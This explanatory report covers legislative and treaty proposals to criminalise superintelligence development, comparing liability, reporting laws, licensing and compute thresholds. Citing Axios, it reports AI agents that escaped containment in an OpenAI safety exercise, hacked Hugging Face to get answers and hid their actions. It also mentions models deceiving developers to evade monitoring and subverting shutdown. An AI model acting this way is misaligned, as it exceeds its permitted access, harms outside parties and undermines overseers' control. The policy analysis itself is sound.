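# Making dangerous AI development a crime: national offences, an international treaty, and how they could be enforced

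## What is being proposed and the terms it uses

In September 2026 legislators in Washington and London put forward bills that would make it a crime to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), which roughly means AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. Nobody has built such a system. The sponsors want to ban attempts to build one and some of the research that leads towards it, first through national criminal law and eventually through a worldwide treaty.

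- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban superintelligence for good and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules.
- ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel took to the UK Parliament, would make it an offence to develop ASI intentionally or recklessly.
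- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty of fifteen articles in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes a pact between the United States and China, open to other states later, that would limit AI training and research.

Other treaty texts include a 2023 draft and a 2025 proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. None of these documents is law. The US bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The British government will not back Sobel's bill, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

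### The technical terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that count keep changing. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in 2023 but no longer is. In these proposals, superintelligence means a single system that could outdo people at breaking into computers, designing weapons, raising money and persuading officials. Chess programs, which have beaten every human player for years, don't qualify because they excel at only one task, and nobody proposes to ban them. Each text sets the exact threshold differently.

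A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are random when training starts. The developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. Developers then usually train the model further on worked tasks and on people's ratings of its answers, which they call post-training. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. This is why, under the ControlAI draft, a court would normally order the destruction of the weights and every backup after a conviction for developing ASI.

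Compute is the computing power used in developing AI. Engineers count it in operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. GPT-4 was the first model to need more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. Its draft treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of that amount.

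Nvidia's H100, an AI chip often used as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. Sixteen of them, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns, would take about two years at full speed to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations (10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) seconds). A data centre with 100,000 would take under three hours. Real training runs leave a good part of the chips' capacity unused, so both would take longer, but the ratio between the two times stays the same.

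A fixed compute limit only works while training methods don't improve. Algorithmic progress is improvement in method that yields the same capability from less compute. If it halved the compute needed every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 6 × 10²³ four years from now, and its developer could train it without crossing a limit of 10²⁴. The MIRI team would therefore restrict some research as well as large training runs.

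### Why a ban would need both a treaty and a statute

A treaty is an agreement between states. Governments negotiate and sign it, and a state becomes a party, legally bound to the other parties, once it has formally accepted the text, usually by ratification. If a state promised to prevent forbidden training runs but did nothing, and an engineer there starts one, the state has broken the treaty, but the engineer has not, because she is not a party to it.

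To meet its treaty obligations, a state passes an implementing law that turns the treaty's terms into duties and offences for people and companies, enforced by police, prosecutors and courts. In some countries courts can apply a treaty directly, but imprisoning someone still normally requires a statute that defines the crime and the sentence. Under the MIRI draft, states would agree not to develop ASI or permit anyone within their jurisdiction to work towards it, and each would have to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the restrictions on research.

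Under the ControlAI draft, activities that take place wholly outside the United Kingdom are not an offence on their own. A company could close its London laboratory, move the whole project and its managers abroad, and lawfully continue work that would be punishable by prison in the UK. The draft would therefore oblige the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the national ban as a first step towards one. Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome that the bill may not deliver such an agreement on its own. The US bill would likewise make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy.

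### The argument for prohibition and the replies to it

Supporters of a ban argue that no known method reliably controls a system more capable than its makers, and that companies and states competing to build one would lose too much by stopping alone. If someone succeeds and then loses control, they say, the harm may be beyond repair, and a trial afterwards would help no one. They conclude that the law has to forbid the work before the harm is done, but opponents dispute every part of this argument.

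In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, contrasts the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI with a risk considered before the first atomic test in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne writes that the AI scientists who now warn of extinction have no such reassuring calculation and see no technical means of control.

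Recent events lend this some support. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during a safety exercise at OpenAI, over a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The episode did little damage. It is good evidence that developers do not reliably control the systems they already have, but weaker evidence that nobody could learn to control stronger ones.

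One reply is that the danger is imaginary. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be enough. He also dismisses recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then builds better AI, as a futurist's trope from the 1960s. Recent evidence counts against that dismissal. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research (cited by Del Schlangen in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). Faster progress is not superintelligence,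 and Newport may still be right about where it ends. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on it alone would restrict nothing. But the bills also forbid steps towards it, and those prohibitions would restrict developers whether or not superintelligence is possible.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the danger seriously but rejects a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well more than he argues for it.

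Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives at least part of an argument. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way, so a pause then would have given safety researchers little to study. Today's models do misbehave, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei therefore concedes that the work is unfinished, but disagrees with Browne about whether researchers can finish it while companies keep building.

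The two camps are fairly close on competition between companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they would halt or delay development if it outran their safeguards, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and wants government support for a joint slowdown, partly because some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult. Unlike the sponsors, he also trusts companies to influence each other somewhat by example. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in it. This may well spread a practice that costs little, but it seems less likely to persuade a rival to shelve its best product. Dave Karpf (2026),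 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes it an awkward judge of how fast development should go.

Opponents of a ban have a stronger argument when they point to competition between states. Amodei calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports much stricter regulation but thinks a permanent ban by one country would guarantee that the United States falls behind. Browne responds in the RUSI commentary that no state gains from a technology nobody can control, so all of them have a reason to agree. That holds for governments that believe control will fail. But a government that trusts its own engineers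 will see an advantage in building the technology, and even one that shares Browne's fears will want to check what its rivals are doing. Competition is a serious objection to a ban by one country alone, but much less serious for a treaty that both the United States and China had joined and could verify.

Supporters and critics also disagree about when the law should intervene. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot" before they act (Miotti, 2026). Schlangen objects in Reason that the US bill would outlaw systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done, and that by its sponsors' own description it would cover models already in use. Marcus thinks the bill focuses on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones. Criminal law does punish dangerous preparation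 elsewhere, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares the bill's proposed prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But nobody can yet identify which AI capability leads to catastrophe as confidently as a prosecutor can say what a nuclear weapon is and does, so Schlangen's objection that the bill is too broad stands even if one accepts that the law should act early.

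The last objection is that a ban would delay or prevent the benefits of more capable AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people would die because of a delay, and those losses are irreversible too. Supporters answer that narrower systems could continue, and the MIRI draft permits AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Nobody knows how much of the benefit such systems could deliver without the general-purpose models behind them. The loss also depends on how long the ban lasts, since a two-year stop would postpone some cures, while a permanent one would give up whatever only a superintelligence could find.

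### A ban, a pause and an offence of recklessness

Public argument tends to treat a pause and a permanent ban as the same thing. Sanders promoted the US bill online as an immediate pause, although it also contains a permanent ban. Marcus could accept the pause but opposed the bill because of the ban.

A permanent ban on superintelligence forbids such systems however carefully someone builds them, and in the US version only a new act of Congress could lift the ban. Some prohibitions state conditions under which development could go ahead. Browne was one of more than 800 prominent people who signed a call to forbid superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe to develop and the public consents. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could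 control them.

A pause is temporary and covers more. Under the US bill, it would stop work on advanced AI by all developers, however careful, until the new agency had its rules and review process in place. Fortune reported that developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The "pacing" that Amodei advocates is milder still. Training continues, but companies take time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

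An offence of recklessness depends on how a person behaves, so it can be committed even if no superintelligence results. In the ControlAI draft, someone acts recklessly if there was a substantial risk that their work could develop or help develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), and they gave that risk too little thought or went ahead anyway, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

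A pause on advanced AI would stop a company from training a large general-purpose model for drug research, even if it tested the model thoroughly and had no interest in superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would not stop the project, and neither would a recklessness offence, as long as the risk stayed low. But if tests showed the model breaking into computer networks without human help, and the managers ignored the results and kept training, a British prosecutor working from the ControlAI draft could use those results as evidence of recklessness, even if the managers still had no wish to build a superintelligence.

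## Choosing between a criminal ban, a licence and civil penalties

A legislature that wants to prevent a dangerous training run can let victims sue afterwards, require developers to report their risks and fine those who don't, forbid development without a licence, or make the work a crime. Three American states have chosen reporting duties. The Sanders-Casar bill combines a licence for advanced AI with a criminal ban on superintelligence.

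### Suing after the harm

Civil liability lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it. It needs no new regulator, and it gives a developer a reason to prevent even accidents that no official foresaw. It suits cases where the cause of the harm is clear and the defendant can pay, such as when an AI agent deletes a hospital's records.

Civil liability is poorly suited to catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion plans a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most 1 per cent of its worth, or $1 billion, so a project expected to earn $5 billion still looks profitable. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their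 shares, and its managers usually keep the salaries they have already drawn.

Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, since insurers would charge more for riskier projects. But private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, so Congress capped nuclear operators' liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers would also have no past claims to use in pricing the loss of control of a superintelligence.

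### Reporting duties and fines

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, and none of them forbids a model for being too capable. All three cover general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three:

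| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but audits and safety frameworks from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

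The Californian statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Employers may not retaliate against employees who manage these risks and report dangers to the authorities.

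Such laws mainly deter concealment. A developer that lies about its risks, hides an incident or breaks its own framework faces a fine. But the developer writes that framework, and it has a reason to promise little because it can be fined for breaking any promise it makes.

SB 53's list of reportable incidents is also narrow. Most of them involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and nobody died when OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could have contested whether the incident met either condition. Even if they had lost, the 15 days allowed for reporting would have started when the company discovered the incident, so the nearly two weeks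 it took to notice would not have counted.

The fines are low because legislators bargained them down. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million and limited several kinds of incident to cases of actual harm. Mondaq reports that New York's fines were originally $10 million and $30 million. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set fines at up to 10 per cent of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that used $1 billion of compute, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times California's present maximum.

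Federal law has no binding requirement of this kind. Latham & Watkins notes that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), introduced in September 2025 with one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor, would make testing compulsory. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to give the Department of Energy whatever it asked for, including code, training data and weights. The department's testers would try to bypass the model's safeguards and look for signs of scheming or loss of control. The Senate sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter lists no action since.

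A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. A year of fines at that rate would total $365 million, which is almost three quarters of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales but under 4 per cent for one with $10 billion. A court could impose more than the minimum. Still, a flat fine is the smallest burden for the richest companies, which can also afford the largest training runs.

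### A licence before development

Hawley's bill would not create a true licence, because developers would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. The New York law is an even weaker control on development. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

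With a true licence, the developer has to satisfy a regulator before it starts. If it goes ahead without permission, the state only has to prove that it needed a licence and didn't have one. That is far easier than proving that a half-trained model could become dangerous.

The Sanders-Casar bill would create a licensing system. After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). Advanced AI here means systems trained on 10²⁵ operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor models throughout their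 life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). National banks in the US are regulated in a similar way. They need a federal charter to open, and the regulator that grants it continues to inspect them afterwards.

Licensing requires a capable regulator. Officials have to understand systems that the developers themselves don't fully understand, and most people with that expertise work for the companies. Large firms can also afford the paperwork better than small ones, so a charter could protect the incumbents. Its strictness would depend heavily on who was president. The pause would end when the department had enough staff and clear rules, so a president hostile to AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted to win a race could grant charters freely. Roll Call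 quotes Donald Trump in September 2026 as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This dependence on the president gives opponents of superintelligence a good reason to want a ban in the statute itself, which no official could waive.

### The case for prison and the replies

Supporters of criminal penalties argue that liability and fines are inadequate. No company can pay for a catastrophe, and a company that expects billions from reaching superintelligence first will treat a fine of a few million as a cost of business. The bill would go further and subject companies to what its sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. But even that leaves the managers free to start again elsewhere. Prison punishes the people who make the decisions, and they can't pass the sentence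 on to insurers or shareholders. Criminal law also covers attempts and conspiracies, so police with a warrant can intervene before the work is finished.

Some people who might face prosecution want the law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. An engineer who fears the work but expects a colleague to do it anyway benefits from a rule that binds them both. The law also makes it harder for a manager to insist on an order that would be a crime to carry out.

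It is less certain how much the threat of prison would deter people. Research on sentencing generally finds that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. A few programmers renting chips are harder to catch than a company with a well-known data centre. A founder who believes that superintelligence will cure cancer may also accept a risk of prison that would deter a fraudster.

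Critics worry that a criminal ban would deter safety research. The US bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive so they can test whether their methods detect it, and a cautious lawyer would tell them to stop if they risked 20 years in prison. An offence of recklessness would also give managers a reason to test less, because alarming results could be used to convict them. The ControlAI draft partly deals with this, because giving too little thought to a substantial risk can itself be reckless. Protecting deliberate experiments requires an exemption or a licence that names the experiment in advance.

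People can avoid a national ban by moving the work abroad, as has happened in reproductive medicine. In 2015 John Zhang, a fertility doctor from New York, had an embryo with DNA from three people implanted in Mexico, because American law effectively barred the procedure. A frontier AI developer would find it harder to move, since it needs tens of thousands of chips and the power to run them, but its researchers could leave with what they know. A state can apply the offence to its own nationals abroad, but not easily to foreign employees, and it needs another government's help to arrest anyone overseas.

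A ban also strengthens whoever is exempt from it. Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, already exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The exclusion matters little for reporting duties, but under a ban it could leave a military laboratory as the only lawful builder of superintelligence, with fewer outsiders watching and no competitor able to check its claims. That would be worse than the ordinary commercial race if the danger comes from the system rather than the builder's motives. American courts also presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so a drafter who wants to bind the government should name it.

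### Crimes of weapons development and cloning

States already imprison people for developing certain things, even if no one is harmed. The US Atomic Energy Act is the closest model for the Sanders-Casar bill because it contains both a ban and a licence. Section 2122 of title 42 of the US Code forbids anyone, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon, except in the government's own programme. Section 2272 sets the sentence at 25 years to life. The new bill's 20-year maximum is lower, although Sanders and Casar liken the two. The act also requires a licence for civilian reactors, and wilfully building or operating a reactor without a licence carries up to ten years in prison.

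Prosecutors can bring charges before anyone has built a weapon. In 2010 they charged Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with conspiring to take part in developing an atomic weapon. He had offered nuclear secrets to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Mascheroni later pleaded guilty to other charges, including passing on restricted weapons data, and was sentenced to five years in prison. The case was relatively simple because the law already treated that data as secret. By contrast, much of the research behind frontier AI is public, and the same methods produce both useful products and dangerous capabilities.

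Biology is closer to AI in this respect, since a laboratory may need the same microbe for a vaccine and for a weapon. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 therefore forbids developing or keeping biological agents of a type and in a quantity that has no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Since 2001 the offence has also covered acts by British nationals abroad, which the offence in the ControlAI draft does not. But a test of peaceful purpose would not work for superintelligence, because nearly every developer has a peaceful purpose and could truthfully say so in court. The fear is that they would lose control of the system anyway, so an AI offence has to depend on the system's capability or the risk it poses.

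Bans on human reproductive cloning avoid this difficulty by targeting one physical act. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. The maximum sentence was ten years in prison. Researchers with a licence could still create cloned embryos for study. In 2004, France set a maximum of 30 years in prison for trying to bring about the birth of a cloned child. The United States has no federal crime of reproductive cloning, though some states ban it.

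In November 2001 the High Court held that cloned embryos fell outside a 1990 statute, which had assumed that fertilisation produced embryos. Parliament passed the British act within weeks to close the gap, though higher courts later read the 1990 statute more broadly. The 1990 definition was written around one method and failed once scientists found another. Parliament could repair it in time because nobody had yet cloned a baby, but a legislature might not get the same chance if its definition misses a new way of training AI.

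In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. China had ethical guidelines against this, but it was not a specific crime. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, after finding that they lacked the required qualifications and had forged ethical approval documents. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. A specific offence of implanting edited or cloned human embryos took effect in China only in March 2021. The case is a strong argument for backing any AI ban with a licensing system, because prosecutors used a rule about who may practise medicine to punish an experiment that no criminal statute named. But the conviction came a year after the births became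 public, when nobody could undo the edits.

### Pauses without criminal penalties

Scientists have also stopped dangerous work without any threat of prison. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape. Researchers largely complied. The moratorium ended in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later, as the feared accidents did not happen.

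The moratorium worked because the field was small, the delay was short and few people stood to lose much money. It did not bind governments. The Soviet Union was then setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that later used genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme.

In January 2012, influenza researchers suspended experiments on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year. In October 2014, the US government suspended new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals before funding them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

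Review of individual experiments replaced both the DNA moratorium and the 2014 virus funding pause, much as charters would replace the Sanders-Casar pause. The government could enforce the 2014 pause by withholding grants, and it asked privately funded laboratories to join voluntarily. Frontier AI companies pay for their training runs with private money, so a pause in government funding would stop some university projects but not the largest runs.

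## Defining what is forbidden

Drafters have defined forbidden AI in four ways: by a system's overall capability, by the compute used to train it, by particular dangerous skills, and by the aim of the research. The Sanders-Casar bill combines the first three. The ControlAI draft uses overall capability, dangerous skills and research aims, and uses compute only for monitoring.

### Overall capability

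The sponsors of the US bill, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of ASI within three weeks. The summary they issued with the announcement of 3 September 2026 defined it as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" mental abilities at least equal to those of people in "a broad range" of fields or tasks. The bill introduced on 23 September covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan in The Next Web. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the bill adds humanity's destruction.

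The new wording is narrower because a model must now outperform people, not just equal them, and must do so on "most" tasks rather than "a broad range" of them. But neither the summary nor Stan's account specifies which people the model is compared with. Suppose an agency tests a model on 100 mental tasks, and the model beats the average adult on 85, a typical professional in the relevant field on 45 and the world's best expert on 10. Under the September bill, the model is a superintelligence when compared with the average adult but not when compared with the professional. Under the earlier summary, it would probably qualify either way. The choice of tasks also matters. If the agency counts translation between each pair of languages as a separate task, almost any language model will beat people on most of the tasks.

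The best models of late 2026 probably already qualify under the summary's wording. They match or beat most professionals at programming, mathematics, translation and answering medical questions, which is a broad range on any ordinary reading. They may also qualify under the later wording if the comparison is with an average adult, but probably not if it is with the leading expert in each field. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that no current model comes close, because the best ones still fail tasks that a competent intern can handle. Those failures don't settle whether a model qualifies, since it could fail many of an intern's tasks and still outperform people at most others.

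The phrase about easy modification matters because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which often hides an ability without removing it, and anyone who has the weights can easily undo that training. Without the phrase, a developer could say that its product refuses and therefore doesn't "exhibit" the ability. But the phrase also makes the developer responsible for changes that strangers might make later with better tools. Neither Stan nor Cappelletti mentions it when describing the introduced bill. A drafter could keep the idea but add a numerical limit, for example by covering any ability that someone could bring out with less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

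The definition of ASI in Senator Hawley's testing bill includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to CongressDocket's summary. The autonomy condition would exclude a system that only answers questions, however well. It excludes fewer systems now than when Hawley introduced the bill in 2025, because developers now run most frontier models as agents.

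The second half of the US definition, on disempowering humanity, is harder to apply. Ganglani reads it as covering a narrow model that could design a pathogen. This is doubtful, because in Cappelletti's account the system must be able to "plan and execute" the destruction, and a design tool that can't obtain equipment or release anything does neither. It is even harder to prove that a system meets the definition. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a post by a lawyer, objects that a rule defined by human extinction can't apply until nobody is left to enforce it. The US bill avoids the literal objection because it depends on what a system could do. But no one can test this by letting a system try to disempower humanity, so prosecutors would have to rely on simulations, tests of separate abilities and expert opinion, and the defence would bring its own experts.

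American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court did not object to laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A ban on ASI falls somewhere in between, because the court would be judging a real system by a catastrophe it has to imagine.

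Section 3 of ControlAI's draft defines ASI as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This describes the feared result more directly than a comparison with people would, and officials could test parts of it, for instance by having a model attack a copy of a police network.

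The section 3 test also has little to do with how intelligent a system is. A hacking system that could shut down police communications across the country might qualify even if it could do nothing else. Elsewhere the draft covers only abilities that a system can use without meaningful human direction. Section 3 lacks that condition, so on a literal reading it covers a tool even if a hostile state's hackers have to operate it. Because the ban also binds the Crown, it might cover software that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, builds for use against foreign networks, if the same software would work against British ones. Adding the condition about human direction to section 3 would solve most of these problems.

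### Compute

Before training a model, a developer can't be sure what the model will be able to do, but it knows roughly how much compute the training will use. This is the main attraction of a compute threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations at which the pause in the US bill would apply.

The size of a language model's training run is about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

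Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is almost four times the bill's threshold. The pause would therefore stop a company from training a model equivalent to one that anyone could download in 2024. The 70-billion-weight version took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so a company could still train one like it.

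The formula is easy to misuse because developers now divide many models into parts, only a few of which process each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting every weight would give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold, but the correct figure, which counts only the active weights, is about 3 × 10²⁴, well below it. Officials would need the developer's records, because an estimate based on the size of the finished file could be far too high.

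A statute also has to specify which operations count. Post-training adds compute, especially when developers have a model attempt millions of problems and reward the successful attempts. They may also use a larger model to write training text for a smaller one. If the law counts each project separately, a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, call the model finished, and begin a "new" project from its weights. The three state laws count later fine-tuning, and a federal threshold would need to do so too. A count of training compute, even a perfect one, would still miss the compute people use afterwards to let a model work longer on a problem or to run thousands of copies together.

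The larger problem is algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take only 10²⁴ in about 15 months and less than 5 × 10²² in three years.

Sixteen H100 chips working at 40 per cent of full speed perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. If the trend continues, a university laboratory with that equipment could, a little over two years from now, reproduce today's 10²⁵-operation model with a year of training. The trend may not hold for a small laboratory, because some improvements may work only in very large runs or depend on training text written by a bigger model. But the threshold would last ten years only if the estimated rate of progress were far too high, and the US ban is meant to be permanent.

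Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported the same trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. They therefore fall below the threshold in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws and in Hawley's bill. Kaplan did not say how many would also fall below 10²⁵. He added that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high, which is another reason for a regulator to inspect the company's records. Anthropic has an interest in how legislators measure AI, but a regulator could check its figures against those records.

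Legislators could lower the threshold as methods improve. According to CongressDocket, Hawley's bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition of advanced AI by rule, but Congress would have to approve it. To keep up with sixfold annual progress, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ within two years, roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The pause would then cover many companies and universities with no interest in superintelligence, and officials would have far more training runs to watch.

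The ControlAI draft sets no compute threshold. Section 4 would require the minister to list compute as a "precursor resource". Chip suppliers and data centres that the minister designates would then have to record who used how much compute and, as far as they knew, for what purpose. A mistake about the right amount of compute would do less harm under this draft, because compute alone wouldn't make anyone's work illegal.

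### Dangerous skills

Under section 5 of the ControlAI draft, the minister would have to list four "precursor skills", each treated as a sign that a system is getting closer to ASI:

- **Cyberattack:** gaining unauthorised access to computer systems.
- **Manipulation:** persuading or deceiving people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm or that damage public safety, public health or national security.
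- **Acquiring money:** obtaining or controlling enough assets, credit or revenue to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- **Developing high-risk technology:** designing, making, modifying or procuring such things as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm.

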